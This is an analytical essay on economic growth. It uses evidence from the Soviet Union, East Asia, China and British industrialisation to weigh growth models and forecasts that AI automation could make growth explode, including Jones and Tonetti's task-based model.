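In 1970 the economist Martin Weitzman estimated the Soviet elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at 0.4. An elasticity that low means extra machines add little output once there are no more workers to run them. Easterly and Fischer (1995), in *The Soviet Economic Decline*, estimated it at 0.37 with later data. They concluded that diminishing returns to capital could explain the whole slowdown in Soviet growth, with TFP growing steadily throughout.

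Saul (2017), in *Low elasticity of substitution or extensive growth?*, repeated the calculation with all series set to 1 in 1950. On those estimates, 1% more capital raised output by about 0.77% in 1950, not far from Feldman's assumption. By 1985, capital per worker had risen about ninefold, according to the growth rates above, and the same formula implies that 1% more capital then raised output by only 0.07%.

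The estimate is fragile, however. *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited* (Beare, 2008) found an error in the equation that made the level of technology jump at the start of each decade. Saul reports that correcting it raises the elasticity to 0.75, with a much larger margin of error. With the corrected equation, TFP growth falls from 2.9% a year in the 1950s to slightly below zero in the 1980s. *Reply to Brendan Beare* (Easterly and Fischer, 2008) accepted the criticism but still found a low elasticity in a modified model. In Saul's account, that model also shows a steep fall in TFP growth, so diminishing returns alone no longer explain the slowdown.

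Weitzman's estimate predicted the slowdown, given the path of investment. When Allen put it into a Solow model with actual investment rates and population growth, the simulated income per person in 1989 was within 10% of the actual figure, even though Weitzman could not have used data from after 1970.

The same formula fails for Japan. In 1950 Japan's income per person was $1,873, compared with $2,834 in the Soviet Union. By 1989 both countries had raised investment to around 35% of output or higher, and Japan ended up with almost twice as much capital per person. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor were 0.4 everywhere, Japan should have stalled too. Instead its income per person reached $17,757, while the Soviet Union's reached only $7,078.

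Allen therefore blames bad investment for most of the difference. Soviet planners spent heavily on modernising old factories and on replacing exhausted mines and oil fields with new ones in Siberia. Between 1975 and 1985, iron and steel plants received 55% more capital and 9% more workers, but their output rose only 10%. In statistical estimates that assume firms minimise costs, this waste will appear as a low elasticity of substitution. Allen also argues that the arms race took engineers and researchers away from civilian industry.

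Labour was nonetheless scarce, and the evidence for this does not depend on any production function. The share of first-shift jobs left unfilled rose from 1% in 1960 to 12.2% in 1985. In the 1970s a research director at the planning agency reported that 10% to 12% of new capital stood idle for lack of workers. The shortage was partly a planning failure, because soft budgets let old plants keep workers that new plants needed. Fixed labour therefore limited Soviet growth, but nobody has reliably separated its effect from that of waste.

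### East Asia with more machines and more workers

Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan grew faster than the Soviet Union and for longer. In 1995 Alwyn Young published growth accounts for all four, covering 1966 to about 1990 and leaving out farming in South Korea and Taiwan. In 2002 Chang-Tai Hsieh re-estimated their TFP growth from wages and returns to capital, the method that Antràs and Voth used for Britain.

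| Growth per year | Output | Capital | Labour, adjusted for skills | TFP (Young) | Hsieh's TFP estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 7.3% | 8.0% | 3.2% | 2.3% | Similar |
| Singapore | 8.7% | 11.5% | 5.7% | 0.2% | Over 2 points higher |
| South Korea | 10.3% | 13.7% | 6.4% | 1.7% | Similar |
| Taiwan | 9.4% | 12.3% | 4.9% | Over 2% | About 1 point higher |

Young concluded that growth of 7% to 10% had come with quite ordinary productivity growth. The four economies invested heavily, taught their workers more, and brought many more people into paid work outside farming. Allen points out that the sources of Soviet growth before 1970 look much the same. Popov (2006), in *Life Cycle of the Centrally Planned Economy*, finds the closest match in the 1950s, which he considers the Soviet economy's best decade.

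The dispute over Singapore shows how much the conclusions depend on measurement. By Young's figures, capital grew 2.8 percentage points a year faster than output, so the capital-output ratio nearly doubled in 24 years. If capital's share of income was stable, the return on capital should have almost halved. Hsieh found that it had stayed constant, which means either that productivity had risen or that the national accounts overstated investment. John Fernald and Brent Neiman later showed that subsidies and monopoly profits can make Young's and Hsieh's methods disagree, and that neither then measures technology correctly. Hsieh's challenge does not change Young's findings for South Korea and Hong Kong, so it does not overturn the general importance of capital and labour.

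An ordinary Solow model can produce growth this fast. Suppose capital is worth two years of output, 5% of it wears out annually, and $\alpha$ is one third. Investment rises to 40% of output, the workforce grows 3% a year, and TFP grows 2%. At first, capital grows 15% a year and output grows 9%. Ten years later, the capital-output ratio has risen to 2.9 and output growth has fallen to 7%. Output growth eventually settles at 6%. If the workforce later stops growing and TFP growth falls to 1%, long-run growth drops to 1.5%, however much people invest.

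South Korea's growth fell from about 10% a year in the period Young studied to about 2% or less in the mid-2020s. Singapore slowed as well, but only after it had become one of the richest countries in the world. In 1994 Paul Krugman compared Singapore's growth with the Soviet Union's and argued that it could not last. He was right that it would slow, but Singapore has had nothing like the Soviet Union's stagnation.

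### China's long boom and slowdown

China grew at nearly 10% a year for about three decades after its market reforms began in 1978. Barry Bosworth and Susan Collins found in 2008 that capital deepening and TFP had each contributed more than 3 points a year up to 2004. Much of that TFP growth came from workers leaving farming rather than from invention or better machinery. In 1978 about 70% of Chinese workers were in farming, where many added little to output, and by the early 2020s fewer than a quarter were. When a worker moves from a field to a factory and produces several times as much, national TFP rises even if neither workplace has improved.

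Chinese firms could also adopt methods already developed in richer countries, through foreign investment, imported equipment and imitation. This makes it hard to isolate capital's own contribution. In a 2012 article, Xiaodong Zhu treated investment that higher productivity had made worthwhile as part of productivity's contribution. Measured this way, productivity accounted for more than three quarters of the growth in output per person from 1978 to 2007.

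China's official growth rate fell from 10.6% in 2010 to 6.0% in 2019 and about 5% a year from 2023 to 2025. Investment stayed above 40% of output, so the incremental capital-output ratio (ICOR), the investment needed for each extra dollar of yearly output, roughly doubled from about 4 to about 8. A planner using the Harrod-Domar formula with the 2010 ratio would have forecast growth of about 10% for the 2020s.

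Diminishing returns are only part of the reason. The working-age population stopped growing in the 2010s, fewer people were left to move out of farming, and China had less to copy because it had caught up in many industries. Local governments and developers also built housing and infrastructure that few people used. These changes came at about the same time, so national totals cannot show how much each one mattered.

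### Was labour the limit?

None of these economies sustained its growth through investment alone. This is strong evidence against the AK model as a description of economies that need workers. It also fits Erdil and Besiroglu's premise that scarce labour keeps growth slow today. If scarce labour caused the slowdowns, they cannot refute Erdil and Besiroglu's prediction, which is about an economy where labour is no longer scarce.

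But the slowdowns do not confirm the prediction either. These countries came closest to unlimited labour when millions of underemployed farm workers could move into industry, and growth then reached 6% to 10% a year. That is far below 30%, but the workers still needed housing and training, and capital was worth about two years of output or more, too much for 30% growth at any normal saving rate.

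Full automation would not stop economies from wasting investment or running out of technologies to copy. If half the investment produced nothing, the AK economy that grows 31% a year would grow only 13%. If Allen is right about Soviet planning, poor investment held back the Soviet economy even as it built up capital quickly, and it could hold back an automated economy too.

Erdil and Besiroglu also cite growth rates as evidence for semi-endogenous theory, which implies that long-run growth should not be far above the fastest population growth, or roughly 3% a year. They consider this consistent with history. Countries that grew at 8% to 10% a year for decades are an exception because they were catching up with richer ones, and their growth slowed as they did so. The exception is reasonable, but it means that fast growth in a poor country cannot count as evidence against the theory.

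### The fastest building on record

In Young's figures, South Korea's capital stock grew almost 14% a year for about 25 years, doubling about every five and a half years. The Soviet stock doubled about every eight years in the 1950s. Both were slower than the doubling every 2.6 years that capital would need to keep pace with an output explosion.

These rates reflect how much output was available for investment at least as much as how quickly builders could work, so they do not show the fastest speed at which people can build. If capital is worth two years of output and 5% of it wears out each year, investing 40% of output makes capital grow 15% a year, close to the South Korean rate. Growth of 30% a year would require investing 70% of output.

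Single industries have grown much faster. *Was Stalin necessary for Russia's economic development?* (Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues, 2012) reports that from 1928 to 1940, Soviet production of pig iron rose 4.5-fold (13% a year), electricity 9-fold (20%) and machine tools 20-fold (28%). China opened more than 40,000 kilometres of high-speed railway in the fifteen years after 2008. Its solar generating capacity rose from about 28 gigawatts in 2014 to nearly 890 in 2024, or 41% a year.

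An industry can expand at roughly 30% a year for a decade, even with human workers and managers. But each of these industries started small and drew steel, power and workers from an economy that was growing much more slowly. If every industry had to grow 30% a year at once, none could rely on the others for spare supplies, and the slowest-growing essential input would limit overall growth.

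## Why has growth stayed steady through 150 years of automation?

The East Asian economies slowed as they caught up with the richest countries, where growth has been much steadier. Income per person in the United States has grown about 2% a year since 1870, roughly a 19-fold rise. Over the same period, electric motors, combustion engines and computers took over much of the work people used to do. In an article quoted by Conversable Economist, Jones points out that many inventions also automated parts of research by giving scientists better tools. If replacing people with machines speeds up growth, the American record should show some sign of it.

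Growth has been less steady than the long-run average suggests. Robert Gordon estimates that US total factor productivity grew almost 2% a year from 1920 to 1970 and has grown about a third as fast since. Income per person stayed closer to its trend, partly because more women took paid jobs. But neither measure shows a lasting acceleration since 1970, even as computers spread.

### More investment and research, but no faster growth

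AK models predict that a lasting rise in investment raises growth permanently. In 1995 Charles Jones compared this prediction with the record of rich countries after the Second World War. Many had raised their investment rates, especially in machinery, but their growth had stayed flat or fallen.

He also fitted a constant growth trend to US output per person from 1880 to 1929 and found that the trend closely forecast the 1987 level. Taxes, schooling, trade and research had all changed greatly in the meantime. Either these changes had no large permanent effect on growth, or their effects happened to cancel out.

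Models based on research did even worse. In Paul Romer's 1990 model, technology grows at a rate proportional to the number of researchers. The number of American scientists and engineers doing research rose from under 200,000 in 1950 to nearly a million in the late 1980s. By the model, growth should have risen about fivefold, but total factor productivity growth did not rise.

Ellen McGrattan defended AK models in 1998 with data from more countries and from as far back as the nineteenth century. Over these longer periods, high investment and high growth roughly coincided, as the models predict. She also argued that investment and growth can diverge for a decade or two in an AK economy, for example if a tax change alters how much people work or which kinds of capital they buy.

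The long-run correlation between investment and growth is real, but Solow's model predicts it too. With a capital-output ratio of 3 and 5% depreciation, an economy has to invest 21% of output to sustain 2% annual growth and 27% to sustain 4%. Faster technical progress would therefore raise growth and investment together. McGrattan's second argument weakens Jones's evidence, because a few decades of data may not be enough to refute an AK model. The Soviet and Chinese slowdowns are harder to explain with such a model, since growth fell by half or more while investment stayed very high.

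### Harder ideas or weak links?

Semi-endogenous theory holds that growth stayed steady as research expanded because ideas got harder to find. Other economists replied that researchers might instead be spreading out over more products, leaving the effort per product unchanged. Bloom and co-authors tested this by looking at single products. They found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In at least this case, ideas got harder to find within a single product.

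If this theory is right, growth of 2% may not last. In 2002 Jones attributed roughly 80% of US growth since 1950 to rising schooling and a rising share of workers in research, neither of which can rise forever. Past automation may only have kept growth from slowing, and Jones raises the possibility that AI will do the same for a while longer. Full automation would change this because the number of machines doing research could grow as fast as output allowed.

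In the weak-links explanation, the weakest steps limit production as a whole. The standard example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings had turned brittle in the cold, a failure that better engines would not have prevented. A desktop computer today has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but Jones notes that people still decide which calculations to run.

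Jones and Tonetti calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some group of tasks. If that group accounts for a share $s$ of output and $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, output is multiplied by

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

Software is about 2% of the US economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by 2% if the elasticity of substitution $\sigma$ is 0.5, and by less than 1% if it is 0.3. On this account, growth can stay steady through a century of automation as long as many tasks still need people.

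A third explanation is that new work keeps appearing. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo showed in 2018 that growth can stay steady if the economy creates new tasks for people as fast as machines take over old ones. This balance would also end under full automation, because machines could do the new tasks too.

### Measuring what automation contributed

Jones and Tonetti combine weak links with harder ideas and try to measure how much past growth came from automation. In their model, output requires a fixed set of tasks, numbered from 0 to 1:

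$$Y = Z\left(\int_0^1 \alpha_i\,Y_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\,di\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}, \qquad Y_i = \psi_{ki}K_i + \psi_{\ell i}L_i$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the importance of task $i$, while $\psi_{ki}$ and $\psi_{\ell i}$ are how much of that task a unit of capital and a worker can do, respectively. $Z$ covers other sources of productivity, such as better product quality. The elasticity between tasks is 0.3 in the March 2026 version. Within a task, capital and people are perfect substitutes, so firms use whichever is cheaper.

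At the moment a firm automates a task, the machine costs the same as the worker it replaces, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving much faster than people do. This gives

$$\text{TFP growth} = g_Z + g_\ell + s_K\,(g_k - g_\ell)$$

where $g_k$ and $g_\ell$ are the average rates at which machines and people get better at their tasks, $g_Z$ is the growth of $Z$, and $s_K$ is capital's share of income.

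If the set of automated tasks stayed fixed, better machines would make those tasks cheap and capital's share of income, $s_K$, would fall towards zero. Automating more tasks raises it again. Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu showed in 2024 that the two effects can balance, so that growth and income shares stay constant while automation is far from complete.

None of the growth rates on the right-hand side appears in official statistics, so Jones and Tonetti infer them. For US private business from 1950 to 2023, the calculation has four steps:

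1. Output per worker and labour's share of income imply that labour-augmenting productivity, the kind that has the same effect as adding workers, grew 2.3% a year.
2. Machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. Concentrating workers on fewer tasks has the same effect as adding workers, and contributed $1.7/(1-0.3)$, or about 2.4 percentage points.
3. That leaves about −0.1% a year for people getting better at their tasks and for all other productivity growth combined.
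4. TFP grew 1.2% a year, so improving machines must account for more than all of it. Dividing by capital's 35% share of income means machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

The second step depends on the assumption that firms automate the most expensive labour first, so that each newly automated task frees at least as many workers as the average remaining task would. Jones and Tonetti defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines tend to find easy what people find hard, such as long calculations, and to struggle with walking and seeing, which people find easy. The assumption is plausible for calculation, but if firms often automated tasks that needed few workers, the method would overstate automation's contribution.

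In ordinary growth accounts, which treat capital and labour as single inputs, the productivity of American capital appears to have fallen by 1% a year since 1950, although machines clearly improved. In the task model, productivity appears to fall because firms spread their capital over more and more tasks.

### An AI tool's count of automated tasks

Nobody has official figures for the share of tasks that machines do. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research, an AI tool that searches and summarises sources, to list essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one in different years. The estimated automated share for private business was 33% in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. Jones and Tonetti call this their "heroic measurement" and plan to repeat it many times to check whether the results are consistent.

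The figures imply that at least 87% of TFP growth after 1950 would have disappeared if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was that year while machines improved as they did. TFP would have risen by about 12% between 1950 and 2023 instead of 140%. In agriculture, the loss would have been 28% of growth. Freezing automation in 1987 would have removed 20% of later growth in the computer industry, 57% in motor vehicles and 50% in both retail and software.

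The counterfactual assumes that inventors would have improved the machines just as fast with far fewer uses for them. It is also sensitive to the AI tool's count and to the elasticity.

| Private business, 1950–2023 | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, automation half as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People and other productivity, at most | 0.4% a year | −0.1% | −0.9% | 1.1% |
| Machines' lead over people, at least | 2.2 points | 3.6 | 6.2 | 0.1 |
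| TFP growth lost by freezing automation, at least | 57% | 87% | 134% | close to zero |

The last cell follows from a machine lead of only 0.1 points. If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the method no longer shows that automation mattered much. With an elasticity of 0.5, automation explains more than all the growth, so people or other sources of productivity must have been getting worse by almost 1% a year. That is hard to believe, so either the elasticity is lower or the count is too high.

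The instructions to ChatGPT also required every task to have existed in 1950. If new human tasks kept appearing, as Acemoglu and Restrepo argue, the share of work left to people fell more slowly than these figures suggest.

The estimates have varied between versions. The January 2026 version by Jones and Tonetti put the machines' lead at 5 points or more, and a summary of their February talk attributed "around half" of past growth to automation. The answer also depends on the definition, since automation contributed nothing under the strictest one, which counts only the moment of switching. The general finding that machines improved faster than people is much more reliable than the 87% figure.

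### Three futures with the same next 75 years

For their forecasts, Jones and Tonetti add a research equation in which output funds research and ideas improve machines much more than people. The number of new ideas each year depends on research with an exponent of 1 and on existing ideas with an exponent of −2, both based on the work of Bloom and co-authors. Each time the stock of ideas doubles, research has to rise eightfold to keep ideas growing at the same rate. Jones and Tonetti choose the pattern of automation to match the shares above and capital's share of income in the same four years, so the match does not test the model.

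Long-run growth depends on whether machines take over the last few tasks. If people always do about 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. If machines do every task by some date, the economy becomes an AK economy with improving machines, and growth explodes. In a middle case, the share of tasks done by people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it.

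In projections that assume past patterns of automation continue, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be at constant growth. For the next 75 years, the three cases are almost indistinguishable. This seriously limits what we can infer from steady growth, because the same record is compatible with stagnation, fast growth or an explosion.

Even the middle case is far from business as usual. Its long-run growth per person is $\Phi n/(1-\Phi)$, where $n$ is population growth of 1% a year and $\Phi$ measures the strength of the feedback between output and ideas. Jones and Tonetti estimate $\Phi$ at 0.95, which implies eventual growth of 19% a year. Growth would be 9% if $\Phi$ were 0.9 and 4% if it were 0.8. By their approximate formula, halving the measured pace of automation and changing nothing else lowers $\Phi$ to 0.57 and long-run growth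 to 1.3%. The model's long-run growth rate therefore depends heavily on the AI tool's count.

Part of the acceleration also comes from an assumption unrelated to AI. Other TFP growth starts at −0.6% a year, to match the past, and then rises to zero. This change eventually adds at least 0.6 percentage points to growth, more than the whole rise from 2% to 2.5%.

In a second calibration, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Income then becomes infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. A simple hyperbolic formula with the same feedback predicts infinite income after 23 years, but the simulation takes about 40 because weak links slow it down. The simulation starts in 2020 with growth already above 4% a year, but actual US growth per person has been slower, even counting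 the pandemic rebound. The simulation is best read as an extreme case, as Jones and Tonetti intend.

Jones presented faster results in May 2026.

| | Past patterns continue | Whole economy like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rates marked along the path, March | 2.2%, 2.5%, 2.9% | 4.2%, 6.1%, 9.6% |
| Growth rates marked along the path, May | 2.3%, 2.6%, 3.0% | 4.7%, 7.3%, 13.0% |
| Infinite income | After 2100, and only if machines take over every task | Around 2060 in the March version |

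Jones and Tonetti published a further version through the National Bureau of Economic Research in November 2026. Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, reports its calculation that if the tasks behind 1% of output become ten times as productive, output rises by less than 1%, but if they become a tenth as productive, output immediately falls by 68%. These numbers imply an elasticity of 0.2, whereas the 0.3 used in March would give a fall of about 39%.

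There is no obvious precedent for losing two thirds of output because so small a part of the economy failed. Economies usually find substitutes or have spare capacity, so an elasticity of 0.2 may be too low for many tasks. But tenfold collapses in productivity are also rare, so there are few direct historical tests. A higher elasticity would weaken the main reason growth accelerates so slowly in the model.

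### Is the past the right guide?

Critics of the forecasts mostly accept the accounting of past growth. The essay *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, written about an earlier version of the forecasts, calls that accounting very reasonable but objects to projecting its parameters forward. In the model, a new idea improves machines at all tasks in fixed proportions, whereas firms have strong incentives to direct research at whichever task is holding back production. Those incentives existed in the past too, so the historical pace of automation already reflects them. The objection matters most if AI makes it easier than before to direct research at a chosen task.

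The model also has no separate stock of AI ideas, so in it AI can speed up its own improvement only by raising output in general. AI may also change the research equation itself, for instance by helping scientists find and combine earlier work, which would make ideas easier to find than the Bloom estimate implies. Decades of data on human researchers cannot rule this out, but the essay gives little evidence beyond anecdotes that it is happening.

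Its proposal to add digital workers as a third input changes less than it may seem, because AI workers that people can buy with output are a form of capital, and the model already contains capital that replaces people. A sudden jump in the number of tasks this capital can do, however, would change the forecast.

The blog Bayesian Investor argues that such a jump has begun. Earlier machines each did one job, whereas AI systems can now apply what they learn on one task to others. The data behind the model end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people seem likely to keep for decades, including calming a dementia patient at night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class. The blog predicts that machines will outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires, and that growth will be at least 30% a year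 by 2040.

The disagreement is mainly about robots. The blog accepts that the model should produce the blog's forecast when given the blog's assumptions. It is also right that the elasticity matters much less once no essential task needs a person. But its forecast date depends on general-purpose robots arriving around the end of the decade, which the growth record can neither confirm nor refute.

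Jones and Tonetti's computer-industry calibration partly addresses the critics' objections. Jones's February slides showed only one set of simulations, while the late-March paper treats AI as a possible break with the past. The paper's model still has one stock of ideas and no separate feedback within AI research, so it does not address the objection about self-improvement.

### Looking for early signs of an explosion

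In 2021 the economist William Nordhaus tested whether the economy was approaching what he called a singularity, a point after which computing makes growth accelerate sharply. He reasoned that if computers were becoming good substitutes for everything else, signs should appear in economic statistics well before that point. Productivity growth would rise, capital would take a growing share of income, and information technology would make up a larger part of the economy.

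Most of his tests came out negative. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of the capital stock were both rising, but so slowly that, if the trends continued, a singularity would be roughly a century or more away. Newer data allow three similar checks.

| Sign of an approaching explosion | Newer US data | Present? |
|---|---|---|
| Capital's share of income rises | 33% in 2000, 42% in 2023 | Yes, but slowly |
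| Computers' share of income rises | About 4.3% around 2000, 3.0% in the early 2020s | No |
| Productivity growth speeds up | No break in TFP growth by July 2026 | No |

The first two rows use figures from Jones and Tonetti. If capital's share kept rising at its average pace since 2000, it would reach 100% around 2170. At its average pace since 1950, when it was 35%, it would take another 600 years. Capital's share also includes monopoly profits, so part of the recent increase may not come from automation.

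The computer figures are good evidence for weak links. Computing power became vastly cheaper and firms bought far more of it, yet they now spend a smaller share of income on it. If the elasticity were above one, that share should have risen. It did rise from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the late 1990s, but then it fell. The series ends before most of the recent spending on AI data centres, which could reverse the decline.

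Productivity is the most current of the three. The TFP finding in the table comes from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's July 2026 review. US output per hour grew 2% to 3% a year in 2024 and 2025, clearly faster than in the 2010s but no faster than in the computer boom around 2000, which faded within a decade.

These tests would give little warning of some growth explosions. In the middle case of Jones and Tonetti's simulation, capital's share stays at about 37% while growth climbs towards 19% a year, so Nordhaus's capital test would never detect the change. Productivity growth would eventually show the change, but a rise from 2% to 2.5% over half a century is smaller than the differences between past decades. The tests are more useful against claims that an explosion has already started, since growth of even 5% a year would soon stand out in the data.

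## Is the Industrial Revolution a precedent for a tenfold rise in growth?

Growth has taken off before, though no statistic yet shows it doing so again. Some people who expect explosive growth base part of their case on this precedent, without using a growth model. They argue that if the growth rate rose more than tenfold once, another tenfold rise, from 2% a year to 20%, is not absurd.

Tamay Besiroglu, co-author of *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, made this argument in *The Great Inflection?* (2023), a debate with the economist Matt Clancy in the magazine *Asterisk*, and on the podcast Hear This Idea (2024). He thinks accelerations on this scale may be "something of a historical norm", since farming sped up growth too. He uses the precedent only to argue against starting with very low odds of 20% growth, so that people judge the other arguments for it on their merits. Clancy grants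 that, given past accelerations, another has some chance of happening, but notes that economists don't usually attribute any of them to a sudden influx of intelligence.

### Fifteenfold, or one percentage point?

In *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, Clancy (2026) puts British growth per head at about 0.07% a year from 1252 to 1652 and 1.02% from 1850 to 1913. The rate rose about 15-fold, but by less than one percentage point. A tenfold rise from 2% to 20% would add 18 points.

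The ratio is large because growth started so close to zero, and that starting rate is the least reliable number in the comparison. At 0.07% a year, income rises by 32% in four centuries. If income in 1252 was a third higher than estimated, there was no growth between 1252 and 1652, and the ratio is infinite. In the Crafts and Mills trends, which start at 0.03%, growth rose 34-fold. Halperin gives rounded figures of 0.01% before the Industrial Revolution, 0.1% from about 1750, 1% from about 1870 and 2% today, a 200-fold rise. In percentage points, growth rose by 0.95 from the 0.07% start, by 1.0 in the Crafts and Mills trends and by 2.0 in Halperin's figures.

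The choice of output measure also matters. Forecasts of explosive growth are about total output, and trend growth in Britain's total output only slightly more than tripled after 1781, from a rate already well above the medieval one.

The same proportional rise in growth can also have very different effects on income. Over fifty years, growth of 1.02% a year raises income by 66%, while growth of 20% a year raises it about 9,000-fold. Without a theory of what sets the growth rate, there is no reason to expect growth to rise by the same ratio again rather than by the same number of percentage points.

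### Were fast years already familiar?

Clancy argues that 20% growth would be stranger now than modern growth rates were in the 1700s. When the Industrial Revolution began, single years with ten times the average growth were relatively common, while years with ten times the world's long-run average are much rarer today. This argument responds to a common defense of 20% growth forecasts, which many people find incredible because such growth is so far outside historical experience. The defense is that someone in the 1700s would have found modern growth just as incredible, and would have been wrong.

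This is partly because growth started from such a low rate. Ten times 0.07% is 0.7%, and a good harvest could easily raise income by more than that. Most adults in 1700 had therefore lived through years when income grew as fast as it did in an average year of Queen Victoria's reign.

But they had not lived through many such years in a row. Income rose by about 90% in the 63 years from 1850 to 1913, nearly three times the percentage gain of the four centuries before 1652. A person in 1700 would have had good reason to doubt a forecast of such growth, but would have been wrong. Clancy's comparison weakens the retort but doesn't refute it, because the surprise was how long the growth lasted.

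### Is yearly volatility the right yardstick?

Clancy then measures the British acceleration against the standard deviation of yearly growth, which is a measure of how far growth in a typical year strays from its average. He asks what rise would be equally large by this measure today. If $\sigma_{then}$ and $\sigma_{now}$ are the standard deviations before industrialisation and now, the method amounts to

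$$\text{new growth} = \text{growth now} + 0.95 \times \frac{\sigma_{now}}{\sigma_{then}}$$

in percentage points. He gets about 2.8% a year for the richest economies. The table compares this with two simpler ways to carry the British rise over to an economy growing 2% a year.

| What stays the same | Growth after the rise |
|---|---|
| The ratio, about 15 times | 29% |
| The rise in percentage points | 2.95% |
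| The rise relative to yearly volatility (Clancy) | 2.8% |

Oddly, the method predicts a smaller acceleration for a steadier economy. If governments learned to prevent recessions, $\sigma_{now}$ would fall and so would the forecast, although technology had not changed. The method would predict 20% growth only if modern growth were about 19 times as volatile as growth before the Industrial Revolution. It would also have failed to predict the East Asian takeoffs. South Korea's growth rose by more than 5 points, but a 5-point rise would count as British-sized only if South Korean growth had been more than five times as volatile as that of pre-industrial England. Clancy could fairly reply that South Korea was catching up and that his figure is for the frontier, but the example shows that low volatility does not prevent a large change in trend.

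Harvests make the problem worse. Wrigley (2003) notes that before the Industrial Revolution most people could not take their daily bread for granted. A bad harvest followed by a normal one produces a year of sharply negative growth and then a year of sharply positive growth, but leaves the trend unchanged. Suppose, for illustration, that harvests typically push output 5% above or below its trend. Yearly growth then has a standard deviation of about 7 points, but average growth over fifty years has one of only 0.14 points, because the swings cancel. A rise of 0.95 points is therefore about an eighth of a standard deviation of yearly growth, but nearly seven standard deviations of the fifty-year average. Random errors in the old data also make yearly growth look more volatile.

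Economists who look for growth accelerations in modern data do use volatility, but they also require the growth to last. *A new approach for identifying growth accelerations* (de Haan et al., 2024) sets a threshold for each country by averaging its mean growth rate and its standard deviation. Growth per head must stay above that threshold for at least eight years, apart from temporary dips. By this test, India accelerated from 2003 to 2019, while Zimbabwe, whose growth was volatile, never did. Volatility helps to separate a real acceleration from a rebound, but it does not limit how large the acceleration can be.

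Clancy's 2.8% is therefore a weak guide to how far growth could rise. But his argument against treating the Industrial Revolution as a precedent for a tenfold rise doesn't depend on that figure, because adding Britain's increase in percentage points gives almost the same answer.

### How quickly did growth rise?

Britain's acceleration was also slow. On Clancy's dates, it took about two centuries, from 1652 to 1850. Clark, in *The Industrial Revolution*, describes a much quicker change, with England's efficiency growth rising from close to zero to close to 1% a year within about 50 years of 1800. That is still two generations, though Clark calls it the blink of an eye in the long history of humanity.

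| | Rise in growth, points | Years | Points per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| British growth per head (Clancy) | 0.95 | About 200 | 0.05 |
| English efficiency growth (Clark) | Almost 1 | About 50 | 0.2 |
| From 2% to 20% in 30 years | 18 | 30 | 6 |
| From 2% to 20% in 10 years | 18 | 10 | 18 |

Even the slower of the two future rises is 30 times as fast as Clark's. The gap is smaller when the rises are compared as ratios, but it remains large. At the pace implied by Clancy's figures, growth took about 170 years to rise tenfold, so a tenfold rise in 30 years would be almost six times as fast. Some forecasts are much higher. Moll and Imas quote Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, who advises people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which they read as growth of 100% a year.

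In the *Asterisk* debate, Besiroglu argued that AI could affect the economy faster than earlier machines did. Past automation replaced small parts of production one at a time, and each required costly changes elsewhere. An AI that could do whatever people do could take over many tasks at once and fit into existing workplaces. The computing power behind it also grows with investment, and the amount that developers used to train AI systems had doubled about every six months over the previous decade. Clancy answered that this increase had not yet sped up economic growth.

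Clancy expects "a billion little bottlenecks" instead of one big one. Crops take a season to grow, and a drug trial has to wait for the disease to progress. Some jobs leave so little data that a robot might have to learn them as slowly as an apprentice. Licences, planning permission and safety approvals add further delays. He thinks none of these would stop explosive growth alone, but together they could keep slowing the spread of AI.

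Besiroglu replies that spending more money can save time. A richer economy could launch dozens of rocket designs at once, instead of launching one rocket a year and learning from each failure, and good simulations could replace some tests. This is convincing for rockets but less so for a drug whose side effects appear after five years, because running more trials at once does not shorten the five years.

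The British record can't settle this dispute, because Britain could not manufacture workers. It also gives no reason to expect explosive growth within a decade or two, so anyone who forecasts that needs another argument for the speed.

### Which part of history should count?

Halperin writes that people can base their expectations on either the steady 2% growth of American output per person or the much longer record of world output, whose doubling time has fallen over a million years from about 100,000 years to a few decades. He leaves open which to use.

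The two records conflict less than they appear to, because one tracks income per person in a single leading country and the other tracks total output, which also reflects population growth. World output has also grown fairly steadily since 1900, at about 3% a year according to a summary of Davidson's report from Coefficient Giving. The long record shows acceleration mainly because it includes the periods before 1900.

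In a very crude analysis, AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) plots world output against its doubling time and finds that the Industrial Revolution looks almost perfectly on trend. If that is right, the Industrial Revolution was part of a continuous acceleration rather than a separate event that might happen again. Roodman's more careful test found that nineteenth-century growth was well above what his trend predicted, which makes the Industrial Revolution look more like a separate event.

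Growth has sped up more than tenfold on two occasions in about 12,000 years, with farming and with industry. If we treat these accelerations as random events with a constant chance per year, the chance of another by 2100 is only about 1%. If the chance is instead constant per doubling of output, it is about one in three by 2100, because Roodman's series contains between 15 and 16 doublings since 10,000 BC and growth of 3% a year would add about three more.

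The history alone gives no reason to prefer one of these counts over the other. Counting by doublings makes sense if a larger economy produces more of whatever causes accelerations, such as ideas, but that assumption is already a growth model. Two events can show that large accelerations are possible, but they are far too few to estimate how likely one is.

### Is AI another electricity?

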